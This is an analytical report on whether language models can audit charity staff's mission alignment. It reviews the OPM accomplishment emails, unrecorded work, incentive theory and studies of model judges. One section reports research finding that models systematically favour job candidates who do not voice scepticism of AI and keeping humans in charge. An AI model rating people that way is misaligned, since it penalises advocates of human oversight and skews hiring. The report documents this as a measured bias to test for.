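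The replies to Musk's email would have been poor records for a mission audit. More than a million people answered, about half the federal workforce, according to Axios' *About half of federal workforce answered Musk email, WH says* (2025). Those who didn't answer were not a random half, because the FBI, the Defense Department, the State Department and the National Security Agency had told their staff not to reply. President Trump still said that people who hadn't responded were "on the bubble", as Megerian, Gomez Licon and Lee (2025) report in *Federal workers start to get a new email demanding their accomplishments*. An audit that penalized people for not replying would have marked down diplomats and intelligence officers who were following instructions.

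A second email from OPM a week later told people whose work was entirely secret to write "All of my activities are sensitive." That protects some secrets, but the replies are identical, so a model can't tell them apart. Other replies were partly written by someone else. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency sent staff sample answers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supplied a template, according to FedScoop's *Agencies take cautious approaches to OPM email asking for list of accomplishments*.

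A nonprofit later obtained about 200 replies from OPM's own staff through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Most were simple lists of the week's work, according to *'Political stunts' and 'efforts to humiliate'*, an article about the release. One worker accounted for the week in hourly and half-hourly blocks, including lunch, and another reported checking email every five minutes. These differences reflect how people interpreted the question at least as much as what they did. The ban on attachments also left readers no way to check the claims in the replies.

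The privacy problems were serious too. OPM had no procedure for handling sensitive replies, and may have stored them in mailboxes, on the specialist's laptop and in an archive. The OPM Office of the Inspector General warned that individually harmless replies could reveal secret activities when read together. OPM answered that it had clearly told people not to send classified information. But the first email did not mention sensitive but unclassified material, and people who feared for their jobs had one working day to respond. An organization planning an audit should decide who can read the records and where to keep them before it asks for any.

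OPM ended the weekly request in August 2025. Its director, Scott Kupor, said managers were responsible for knowing what their teams were doing and had many other tools to find out, according to CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*.

### Work that leaves little text

The sociologists Star and Strauss argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is inherently visible or invisible, and that people always see it through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed situation. A language model's only indicator is text, which captures some jobs much better than others.

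Preventing a problem leaves especially little text. Suppose one adviser rings a landlord at the first missed payment and settles the matter in five minutes. Another lets the arrears grow for three months, then saves the tenancy with a dozen letters and a court appearance. The second adviser's file is full of evidence that they looked for ways to keep the tenant at home, while the first adviser's may contain one line. A model that reads only the files could easily rate the second adviser higher, even though the first did the better job.

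*Invisible Labor* (2025), a paper on open-source software, describes four kinds of work that organizations overlook: teamwork, physical care, administration and emotional labor. Emotional labor includes mentoring colleagues and encouraging them to speak up in meetings.

It has proved difficult to measure how much work leaves no record. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Meluso, Casari and colleagues, 2024) treats work as fully visible only if someone has recorded it, shared the record widely and made it accessible to people who can understand it. The 142 open-source developers surveyed reported that about two in three of their tasks were not fully visible, even though open-source projects keep public logs of every change to the code.

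The number is uncertain, however. Developers rated their work as more visible if the researchers had first prompted them to think about visibility rather than invisibility. The study also counts work as less than fully visible if only one other person knows of it, and an employer with access to private files might find some of that work. On the other hand, a housing adviser probably does more by talking than a programmer does, so more of the adviser's work may go unrecorded. The survey makes a large unrecorded share plausible, but an organization would have to measure its own.

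Some people do more of the uncredited work than others. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues studied tasks that help an organization but do little for the career of whoever does them. When a large university emailed 3,271 faculty members asking for committee volunteers, 7.0% of the women and 2.6% of the men agreed.

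To find out why, they ran an experiment with 150 students. Groups of three had two minutes to find one volunteer. The volunteer earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each, but if nobody volunteered, everyone got $1. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times. The gap disappeared in single-sex sessions, which suggests the gap comes from what people expect of each other rather than from a fixed preference for helping. When the researchers added someone to ask for a volunteer, that person asked women more often.

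Some uncredited work is recorded, as when a committee keeps minutes. But many uncredited tasks, such as settling in a new colleague, leave little text. If women do more of these tasks at the charity too, an audit of case notes will understate their contribution even if the model assesses every note fairly.

### When staff move toward what the audit can measure

Once an audit's results affect people's pay or jobs, staff have a reason to do less of the work it misses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when this effect is bad enough that an employer should not reward the measured work at all.

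In their model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The worker can move attention freely between them, so the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. The worker will also do a certain amount without any incentive and, within that amount, will divide the time as the employer asks. The whole job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention.

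Under these assumptions, the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task. The worker then follows the employer's instructions and splits the time between both tasks. If the employer adds even a small reward for the measured task, an hour on it pays more than an hour on the other task and is no harder for the worker. The worker therefore spends every hour on the measured task, and the job's value falls to zero. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

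A mission audit fits the model if staff can earn a bonus for a good score or get into trouble for a flag. An audit that never affects individuals mostly avoids the problem. The model's assumption that people will work without incentives fits charity staff well, but its assumption that they can move their attention freely between tasks fits less well. An adviser can't ignore a ringing phone, and one who loves teaching new colleagues will keep doing some of it whatever the audit rewards, so their attention would shift only partly toward the rewarded work.

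Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for the case where the worker does some of both tasks and the tasks need not be perfect substitutes. Writing *r* for recorded work and *u* for unrecorded work that the employer cannot measure at all, the best reward for recorded work is

(B*r* − B*u* × C*ru* / C*uu*) / (1 + risk term)

B*r* is the value of a little more recorded work, and B*u* is the value of a little more unrecorded work. C*ru* is how much doing more of one raises the worker's cost of doing more of the other, and C*uu* is how quickly the cost of additional unrecorded work rises as the worker does more of it. The risk term grows with measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk.

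The best reward for recorded work depends most on the sign of C*ru*, which describes how recorded and unrecorded work affect each other. If they compete for the same hours, C*ru* is positive and the best reward is smaller, possibly even negative. If doing one makes the other easier, C*ru* is negative and the best reward is larger. For instance, an adviser who writes clear case notes may find teaching easier because the notes supply examples, so rewarding good notes could increase both. A charity should therefore ask staff which unrecorded tasks they drop when they are busy with paperwork, and which ones the paperwork helps with.

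To see how large the loss could be, suppose an adviser works 40 hours a week, and the week's value to the mission is the square root of the product of recorded and unrecorded hours.

| Recorded hours | Unrecorded hours | Change in recorded hours | Mission value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | – | 20.0 | – |
| 25 | 15 | +25% | 19.4 | −3% |
| 30 | 10 | +50% | 17.3 | −13% |
| 35 | 5 | +75% | 13.2 | −34% |
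| 40 | 0 | +100% | 0 | −100% |

If an adviser moves from an even split to 35 recorded hours and 5 unrecorded ones, the model has 75% more recorded work to read, but the value to the mission falls by a third. Moving the first five hours lowers the value by only 3%, so in this example a small shift toward recorded work does little harm.

The result depends on the starting split and the formula. An adviser who begins with 10 recorded hours and 30 unrecorded ones produces 17.3, and would produce more by moving toward an even split. If an hour of either kind were always worth the same, every split would have the same value, and the audit would do no damage by shifting hours between them. Using the square root means assuming, without having shown it, that each kind of work needs the other, though that seems right for advising tenants and training advisers.

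### More activity, but not as much more output

Recorded activity can also differ from results when nobody is trying to please an auditor. Software is a good place to check this because developers' tools log nearly every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers a year earlier. The estimates below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

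| What the log counts | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Proposed changes sent for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

An auditor who counted commits would conclude that these developers had nearly tripled their contribution, but they released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code. They also found that the number of new apps on four large marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

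The study is limited as evidence for an audit because it measures quality only indirectly and leaves out software that companies build for internal use. It also counts activity, whereas a model judge would read the content, and a good one might detect that 2,000 new lines did very little. Even so, the same problem could easily arise with case notes. Once advisers use AI to write them, a long and careful note will take almost no effort and will be much weaker evidence of the work behind it.

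An organization might respond by making staff commit to measurable results in advance. In August 2026 SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, described how the personnel team at MedeAnalytics, a healthcare analytics company, uses ChatGPT to check about 1,000 employee goals that partly determine bonuses. The team checks that each goal is specific and measurable, and compares it with the objectives of the relevant executive. The model classifies each goal as direct ownership of an outcome, a contribution through support work, or not aligned, and gives a reason. People send unclear cases back to the executive. The work used to take a team a working day or more and now takes minutes.

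The group for support work is a sensible feature that the VA contract tool badly needed. But the model reads what people plan to do, not what they did, so it can check intentions at most. SHRM reports the time saved but no error rate. Requiring measurable goals also recreates Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem. "Close 40 cases without an eviction" would pass, while "be the person new advisers turn to" probably would not, and the bonus would then reward only the first.

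### Could a model find the hidden work?

*Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (Dellarocas, 2026) is more hopeful. Dellarocas, a professor of information systems at Boston University, agrees that ordinary measures miss mentoring, problem solving and good judgement, but argues that much of this work leaves traces in decision memos, project reviews and meeting transcripts. Searching for those traces used to be too expensive. A manager could now ask an AI assistant to find occasions when an employee changed the direction of a project or helped someone solve a technical problem.

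The proposal requires every example to link to its source so that a manager can check it. Employees see the examples first and choose which ones to include. The search covers formal documents but not private messages or casual conversations. The AI only finds evidence and never gives a rating.

The argument is strongest for people who already do much of their work in documents. An engineer who points out a flawed assumption in a design review may get no credit in a count of finished tasks, but a model could find the comment in seconds. The argument is weaker for informal help, because the safeguards exclude the places that hold most of the written record of it. A new adviser who is stuck will usually send a colleague a private message or walk over to their desk. Searching those messages would invade staff privacy, but excluding them would miss much of the mentoring. Because employees have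 the right to choose the evidence, the search would also rarely reveal work that departs from the mission, so it is more useful to staff responding to a flag than to auditors looking for work to flag.

Dellarocas reports no test of the idea, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *CLARA* (2026) describes a tool that uses transcripts of group discussions to rate how well the groups collaborate. On most dimensions the model's scores fell within the range of the human raters' scores, though agreement was weaker on some. So a model can recognize collaboration reasonably well when given the right conversation.

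Finding the right conversation is a separate problem. *SlackBench* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about collaborative software projects, and many of the questions require searching a large collection of work records. Three researchers, who were allowed AI tools, averaged 84.5%, and most of the leading agents did much worse. The agents used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger models have since appeared, so the gap may have narrowed. But the agents were searching for things that were in the records, and even a better model can't find a conversation that nobody wrote down.

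A fair test of Dellarocas's idea would need a list of helpful acts that doesn't come from the records. The charity could ask 30 advisers to note each day, for four weeks, who had helped them and how. A model would then search the formal documents for the same period, without access to the notes. If the advisers listed 200 acts of help and the model found 60 of them, it would have found 30%. The researchers should also ask the people involved about any examples that appear only in the model's list, since daily notes miss things too.

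With the advisers' consent, the model could then repeat the search with work messages included. If it found 140 of the 200, the charity would know roughly how much evidence the privacy rule excludes. The researchers should also check whose help the model missed. A search that finds half of everyone's mentoring is more useful than one that finds nearly all of the office staff's and almost none of the outreach workers'. The researchers should word the daily question carefully, because Meluso and colleagues' respondents gave different answers after a small prompt about visibility.

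### Checking the work with no paper trail

In the meantime, an organization can run a simpler check before the audit by asking a few people in each job to list last week's tasks, the hours each took and where, if anywhere, the task left text. A call adviser might have records for 35 of 40 hours and a team leader for only 12. A model could reasonably judge the adviser's work from those records, but the team leader's would cover less than a third of the job. A workable rule is to give no overall verdict on anyone whose records cover less than half of their hours. The threshold is arbitrary, but using it is better than treating a lack of records as a sign of bad work.

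Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should group easily measured tasks into some jobs and hard-to-measure tasks into others, and reserve strong incentives for the easily measured jobs. The charity could audit its call team closely and have the outreach workers assessed by a supervisor who goes out with them.

The organization should also sample the unrecorded work directly. An auditor could pick 20 half-days at random and, for each, ask both the worker and someone else who was there what happened, since the worker's account alone would be just another self-report. If 6 of the 20 included clear mission work that appears in no record, the estimate is that 30% of half-days do. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so this method can reveal a large gap but can't measure it precisely.

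Two further checks take little effort. The auditor can ask everyone "Who helped you do your job this month, and how?" and look for people who are named often but have few records. The auditor can also compare the number of records for flagged and unflagged people in the same job. If the flagged people have fewer, the audit may be measuring how much they write down, and a person should look into their work before anyone acts on the flags.

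Recording everything to close the gap would be a mistake. Meluso and colleagues point out that working out of view also gives people autonomy, flexibility and privacy. A tenant may mention a violent partner only because nobody is taking notes, and an adviser may admit a mistake to a colleague only because no manager will read about it. The charity needs both conversations, so it should accept that its audit will never cover them.

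## How accurately models rate people's work

A model that scores work using an organization's criteria and records will make errors, but so do the supervisors who rate staff now. The model needs to rate work more accurately than they do.

### How people rate each other

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compiles ratings that earlier studies collected from real firms, including a survey of 63 Fortune 100 companies and data from a multinational with more than 6,000 managers. On five-point scales, supervisors very rarely used the bottom two levels. The most common rating was the middle level or the one above it. Researchers call the generosity "leniency" and the clustering around the midpoint "centrality."

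People also disagree when they rate the same work. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of practice at applying the scale the same way, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.45 to 0.64.

Training raters on a narrower task can remove some of the differences between them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that on four sets of English student essays, the average scores of the two trained markers differed by no more than 1% of the scale. They still disagreed about individual essays, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.77. The standard for a model is therefore fairly low if it replaces one busy supervisor, and higher if it replaces two trained people with a scoring guide.

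### One model, three kinds of evidence

Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate performance in three settings, each with a clearer standard than the last.

The researchers began with the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They gave the model each executive's name and company and the year 2024, and asked for a rating from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding". About 60% of the executives got the middle rating, and almost none got the lowest. The researchers then told the model to give a 1, the lowest rating, only to the worst 20% of S&P 500 chief executives, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% of them, about one person, and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated five executives at once, its ratings spread out more, but still only 0.8% got a 1, and the average rating went up.

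Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this generosity from its training text, since people tend to write positively about leaders. That is plausible, but they did not test it. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) reported similar bunching earlier. When GPT-4's instructions included the criteria, it gave essays nearly the same average grade as human markers did, but its grades varied less than a third as much as theirs.

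In the next test, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications of up to 200 words for three entry-level jobs, each at one of five quality levels. A separate copy of the model rated them without being given the intended level. When it rated applications one at a time on the ordinary scale, it missed the intended level by 0.75 points on average, mostly because it rated weak ones too high. When it rated five together, the average error fell to 0.51. When it was also instructed to sort them into fifths, it put about 20% in each band, which it had not done with the executives.

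This test was probably easier than judging real work because the same model wrote and rated the applications. Its example of a very bad application is also a single rambling sentence from someone who "used Excel a bit".

The last test had a measured result. In an earlier experiment, workers on MTurk, a website for small paid jobs, had copied text from 100 hard-to-read images on ten pages. Human raters saw a worker's score on one random page, plus the average and spread for all workers, and estimated the worker's score on all ten pages. Some raters knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information. Their results imply that it followed this rule almost exactly:

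rating = 42.5 + 0.525 × (page score − 42.5)

Here 42.5 is the average percentage for all workers. A worker who got 3 of the 10 images right has a page score of 30 and receives a rating of about 36. The rule moves the page score about halfway toward the average because a single page may have been unusually hard or easy. The resulting rating is close to the best estimate the information allows.

On average, the human raters gave the page score about the same weight as the model did, but people who saw identical scores gave very different ratings. The page score and whether a bonus was at stake together explained 27% of the variation in human ratings and 99% of the variation in the model's. The model's average error was 8.9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one. People raised their ratings by about 10 points when the rating affected someone's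 pay, but the model did not.

### Which test a mission audit resembles

The copying task is the least like a mission audit, though a company selling audit software would probably quote its result. The model received a number, an average and a spread, so it could rate a worker by arithmetic. In a mission audit, nobody can tell the model what percentage of an adviser's work served the mission, because the audit is supposed to find that out.

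The chief-executive test used a standard about as vague as many mission statements, but it gave the model no records of anyone's work. It shows that a model with almost no information about a person may give them a pleasant, average score. An audit will have the same problem with staff who leave few records, and a verdict of "unclear" would be more honest.

The job applications are the closest match to an audit, because the model had to read text about a person and judge it against a standard. But an audit would use case files that record what someone did, rather than their own account of what they can do. An audit with concrete criteria and full records might do about as well as that test. One with a broad question and sparse records would probably tend toward flattering, middling ratings like those of the chief executives.

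An organization can make its audit somewhat more like the copying task by telling the model what ordinary work looks like. If people at the housing charity read 100 calls and find that in 70 of them the adviser looked for a way for the tenant to stay, the model can compare each adviser with that baseline.

### Newer tests on conversations and essays

Some newer studies have models rate what people said or wrote. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on practice conversations between clinicians and simulated patients. The models rated how well clinicians empowered the patient, were explicit and showed empathy. The researchers compared each rater's scores with the average of the other human raters' scores. The correlations were 0.63 to 0.83 for the five human raters and 0.76 for the best model, GPT-5.4.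 GPT-5.4 read only transcripts, whereas the human raters had either taken part in the conversations or could watch recordings.

This is good evidence that a transcript can be enough for rating how someone talks to a client, although the researchers chose GPT-5.4 using the same ratings, which slightly inflates its score. GPT-5.4 also agreed with the human raters much less on one skill than its overall score suggests. Its correlation with them was 0.80 for empowering and 0.67 for empathy, but only 0.43 for being explicit. GPT-4.1, a much older model, reached 0.60 on that skill. Hasan and colleagues don't know why the skill was so hard to judge. An auditor should check the model on every criterion rather than guess which ones it can judge well, since explicitness might have seemed the easiest of the three to see in a transcript.

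How closely models agree with human raters varies with the trait. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, the model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and models rated the behavior of AI systems, and the correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference. Many organizations' values are more like deference than like a specific behavior such as keeping good notes.

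Sunkavalli's study shows a different kind of error. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model scored the essays 30 points higher than people did on average, and the harshest 189 points lower. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it stays the same if a judge takes 100 points off every score. An audit that flags everyone below a fixed score could therefore flag very different numbers of people depending on which model it uses.

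Eleven of the twelve models were harsher than the human markers, whereas GPT-5-mini rated chief executives and weak applicants too generously. Severity varies with the model, the task and sometimes the wording of the instructions. It also changes with updates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If an organization updated its model between two annual audits, its staff's scores could fall sharply even if their work had not changed.

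The usual remedy is to have people score a sample and then shift the model's scores by the average difference. With 100 essays, this reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 160. The shift helps when a model scores every essay too low, but it doesn't fix errors specific to a particular essay.

### Setting up the scoring

Rating several people together reduced the error on job applications by almost a third, and Rilke and Sliwka recommend it. But it has a serious drawback for a mission audit. An adviser's score would depend on who else was in the group, and one adviser would rank last even in a group of five excellent ones. An instruction to sort staff into fifths would put 20% in the bottom band even if everyone served the mission well.

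It is fairer to judge each record separately when deciding which to flag, and to compare records only when deciding which flagged ones a person should read first. Examples with verdicts can give the model something to compare a record with other than colleagues' records. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that longer instructions with more examples brought ten models slightly closer to human ratings of how toxic a sentence was. The longer instructions made almost no difference to ratings of positive or negative tone, on which people already agreed more.

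The model should also judge one criterion at a time. Otherwise a good general impression can raise every score, which researchers call a halo effect. For example, the model might credit an adviser with looking for alternatives because the adviser was warm, even though the adviser never looked for any. Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score each of five criteria in a separate request, and this roughly halved the unexplained correlation between the scores.

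The choice of scale matters less, and the evidence conflicts. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on three scales. Models and people agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on 0 to 10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used newer models and found that finer scales, such as 0 to 100, did slightly better than seven-point ones. They clearly warn against only one scale, −3 to 3, on which the models overestimated how toxic sentences were, probably because they treated zero as "neutral".

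For flagging cases, the labels "serves", "departs" and "unclear" are probably better than any numerical scale. The organization has to decide whether to look into a case, and an employee can dispute "you did not look for a way for the tenant to stay" much more easily than a score of 2.8. Yes-or-no criteria also gave good agreement with human reviewers in *SLR-Eval*.

More detailed instructions can make a model judge more strictly. In another of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, models decided whether answers to very hard exam questions matched the correct ones. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. With brief instructions, 81% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted, and the rest were correct answers they rejected. With long instructions, the share of accepted wrong answers fell to 52%. Auditors who add a page of guidance should therefore check whether the added length alone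 has increased the number of flags.

Paying for longer reasoning made no difference to accuracy in that test, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it on the clinicians' transcripts. An organization could spend the money on human checks instead.

### Scores that follow style and attitude

A model may also reward people for how they express themselves. In *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated transcripts of job interviews with 99 people in India and 95 in the UK, with names, cities and employers removed. Both models still gave the Indian candidates lower scores for hireability, general impression and storytelling. After adjustment for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and confident or hesitant wording, GPT-4o still rated the UK group 0.44 points higher for hireability on a five-point scale.

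Part of this gap may reflect real differences. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The transcription software may also have made more errors with Indian accents. Rao and colleagues compared the models' scores for the two groups with each other, not with human ratings of the same interviews, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from errors by the models.

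They also inserted names that suggested different genders, castes and regions of India into 50 of the Indian transcripts, and found no robust effect. An audit can't rely on removing names to close the gap between the countries, because the gap appeared in transcripts that had no names.

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a candidate's attitude to AI by varying only that attitude. They had a model rewrite the introduction of each of 566 real résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one described using AI without taking a position, one did not mention AI, and one was sceptical of it. The sceptical version was polite and professional, and stressed checking AI's output and keeping people in charge of decisions. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

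All seven models preferred the neutral version to the sceptical one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's preference was equivalent to choosing it about 86 times in 100. The models often explained such choices by calling the preferred candidate more "efficient" or "strategic". Open enthusiasm for AI was a less reliable advantage. Four models clearly preferred it to neutrality, but Gemini 3 Flash strongly preferred neutrality.

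The effect is large partly because the candidates were otherwise identical. When Mao and colleagues compared candidates with different qualifications, those differences limited the effect. Still, the result should worry an organization whose mission calls for caution. An adviser who writes "I checked the system's suggestion with the tenant first" is being careful, but a model might rate this as inefficient.

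Mao and colleagues then simulated company boards to see what might happen if such screening filled an organization with people who trust AI. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards, while both approved 97.5% of sound ones. Every board member was GPT-4o playing a role, and a model told to trust AI will approve more proposals, so the simulation is weak evidence about real boards.

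Telling the judge to ignore attitudes to AI did not solve the problem. With GPT-4o, the instruction nearly removed the preference for AI enthusiasts over candidates who didn't mention AI. But the preference for candidates who didn't mention AI over sceptics grew from 13 points to 82, where 100 would mean that the sceptic always lost. Mao and colleagues also had the model score skills, impact and professionalism separately and record the attitude to AI in a field that did not count. This reduced the preference for enthusiasts from 81 points to 14, but the preference for candidates who didn't mention AI over sceptics rose to 63.

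The separate scores were meant partly to make the model base each one on evidence in the résumé. No study appears to have tested whether models judge more accurately when they must quote the record. An audit should require quotations anyway, because they let a person check the verdict quickly. If the verdict is that an adviser never discussed staying, and no quotation comes from the middle of the call, the reader knows to check there. However, a biased model can easily find a real sentence to criticize, so quotations don't show that it chose its evidence fairly.

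The charity can check whether writing style biases the model's scores, much as Mao and colleagues did. Someone rewrites 30 case notes in a plainer or more polished style without changing the facts, and the model scores both versions. Any consistent difference between the two sets of scores comes from the style.

### When models agree with each other

Several models can agree on a rating that is wrong, because they learn from similar text and by similar methods and so can make the same mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-processing research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly checked it against human judgement.

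In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models rate the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. One of the three criteria, task quality, had requirements that a rater could check. The paper treats the other two, invented content and natural-sounding language, as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between two raters.

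| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Model-person agreement as a share of agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 66% |
| Natural language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |

When rating natural language, the models agreed with each other exactly as well as the people did, but their shared judgments were largely different from the people's. Agreement between models therefore doesn't show that they rate as well as people. Checking whether an adviser mentioned an alternative to moving is more like rating task quality, while judging whether the adviser "truly put the tenant first" is more like rating natural language.

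An older workplace study found the same pattern with some pairs of models. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could check summaries of more than 13,000 comments from a staff survey. Two of the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, but no model's agreement with the human raters exceeded 0.44.

Shared errors also limit what a larger panel can add. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

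effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.39, three judges provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, five as much as 2.0, and nine as much as 2.2. Even an unlimited panel would only match 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result when nine models from seven families answered questions about how sentences relate. Together they provided as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and judges beyond the fifth added almost no information.

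In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models rated 84 cases that a judge called Decider had confidently gotten wrong. The models made the same mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

A small panel of models can still be useful. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models' ratings reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. In *SLR-Eval*, where the criteria were concrete and a single model already did well, taking the majority of nine verdicts raised agreement with each human reviewer by only about one percentage point.

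Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that averaging several models' ratings can bring them much closer to people's ratings, even on subjective criteria. For natural language, a single model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's ratings. Averaging five models raised this to about 0.38, and the projected limit for a panel of any size was about 0.40. A third person's ratings reached 0.43, a small gap that adding more models of the same kind won't close. On task quality, the average of two models correlated more strongly than the third person did.

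Using two or three models from different companies is probably worth the cost, especially if a person reads the record when the models disagree. Beyond two or three, another human reviewer is likely to add more than another model.

The choice of human reviewers also matters. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models and a group of paid online workers rated summaries that experts had also rated. On three of the four criteria, the models agreed with the experts much more than the online workers did. If the charity tests its model against whichever staff are available, it could reject a good model or accept a bad one. It should use people who have advised tenants for years, and have them rate the calls separately before they see the model's verdicts.

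## Inferring what someone intended from what they wrote

When a model flags a piece of work, a manager will usually want to know why the person did it. The model will readily produce an explanation, but that explanation is much weaker evidence than the model's reading of the work itself, because a record of what someone did seldom includes their reasons.

### Four questions about one call

Suppose a landlord offers a tenant £2,000 to leave, and an adviser at the housing charity tells the tenant to accept. An auditor could ask four questions about the call.

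| Question | Can the text answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the adviser do? | Usually. The transcript contains the advice. |
| What did the advice cause? | Partly. Someone has to find out where the tenant is living six months later. |
| What did the adviser mean to achieve? | Seldom. The text may hold clues, or the adviser's own explanation. |
| Is the adviser committed to the mission? | Hardly ever from one record, and only weakly from many. |

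An adviser's results can easily differ from what their motives would suggest. A committed adviser can give terrible advice, and one who cares only about the salary may save the most tenancies in the office.

"Committed" is also unclear. It could mean devoted to tenants, to the charity or to its managers, and a model asked about commitment will probably use one of these meanings without specifying which.

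A mission audit requires evidence of what the adviser did and what resulted, but not of the adviser's motives. Even effort can be judged mostly from actions. An adviser who is trying to save a tenancy will usually call the landlord or apply for a grant, and the model can look for those actions.

### Five hard cases

The same record often fits both a loyal employee and a disloyal one. In each case below, a fact from outside the text would clarify the employee's intent more than a closer reading could.

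| What the record shows | Innocent reading | Damaging reading | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee calls the charity's flagship project a waste of money | They want the money to help more tenants | They want the project to fail and are holding it back | Whether they do their own share of the project on time |
| An adviser pays a tenant's arrears without the required second signature | Bailiffs were due that afternoon and nobody could sign | The tenant is a friend | The eviction date, and any link between the two |
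| An adviser's notes keep repeating "keeping tenants in their homes", but tenants wait weeks for a reply | The adviser means it and has far too many cases | The words are a cover for neglect | The adviser's caseload compared with colleagues' |
| Someone posts "Another eviction, another closed case!" in a private channel | A bitter joke among tired colleagues | They push tenants out to close cases | How their own cases ended |
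| An employee reports the charity to its regulator | They found a real breach | They have a grudge and invented one | Whether the report is true |

Motive matters less than it seems in two of these cases. The tenants who waited weeks for a reply got poor service under either reading, so the audit should flag the delay and ignore the slogans. If the report to the regulator is true, the breach is real even if the person who reported it held a grudge. The charity should leave such reports out of the audit, partly because flagging them would discourage others from reporting breaches.

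### How strongly a message favours one reading

A simple ratio measures how much a piece of text says about the person who wrote it:

evidence ratio = share of staff working against the mission who would write it / share of committed staff who would write it

If 30% of staff working against the mission would write the complaint about the flagship project, and 10% of committed staff would, then someone working against the mission is three times as likely to write it as someone committed to it. The chance that the writer is working against the mission is 75% only if half the staff are. If such staff are rare, most people who write the complaint will be committed.

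Other messages give very different ratios. All the percentages here are invented for illustration.

| Message | Staff working against the mission | Committed staff | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This project is a waste of money" | 30% | 10% | Damaging reading, 3 to 1 |
| The same, with a detailed plan for spending the money better | 4% | 8% | Innocent reading, 2 to 1 |
| "I'm proud that we keep tenants in their homes" | 60% | 60% | Neither |
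| "I told her to move out because it closes the case" | 5% | 0.1% | Damaging reading, 50 to 1 |

Text can sometimes nearly settle what someone's motive was, but usually only when they state it outright. Praise for the mission is worthless as evidence of motive if everyone writes it.

The ratio also depends on facts outside the message. If the project is failing, perhaps 30% of committed staff would complain about it too, and the ratio would fall to 1. The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two pieces with a ratio of 3 give a combined ratio of 9. But ten complaints by one person about one project are hardly independent, since anyone who writes the first will probably write more. An auditor who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence of disloyalty will greatly overstate the case.

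Nobody appears to have measured these shares in any workplace, but an auditor who has to guess them will at least consider how many committed people would have written the same thing.

### How much intention a text contains

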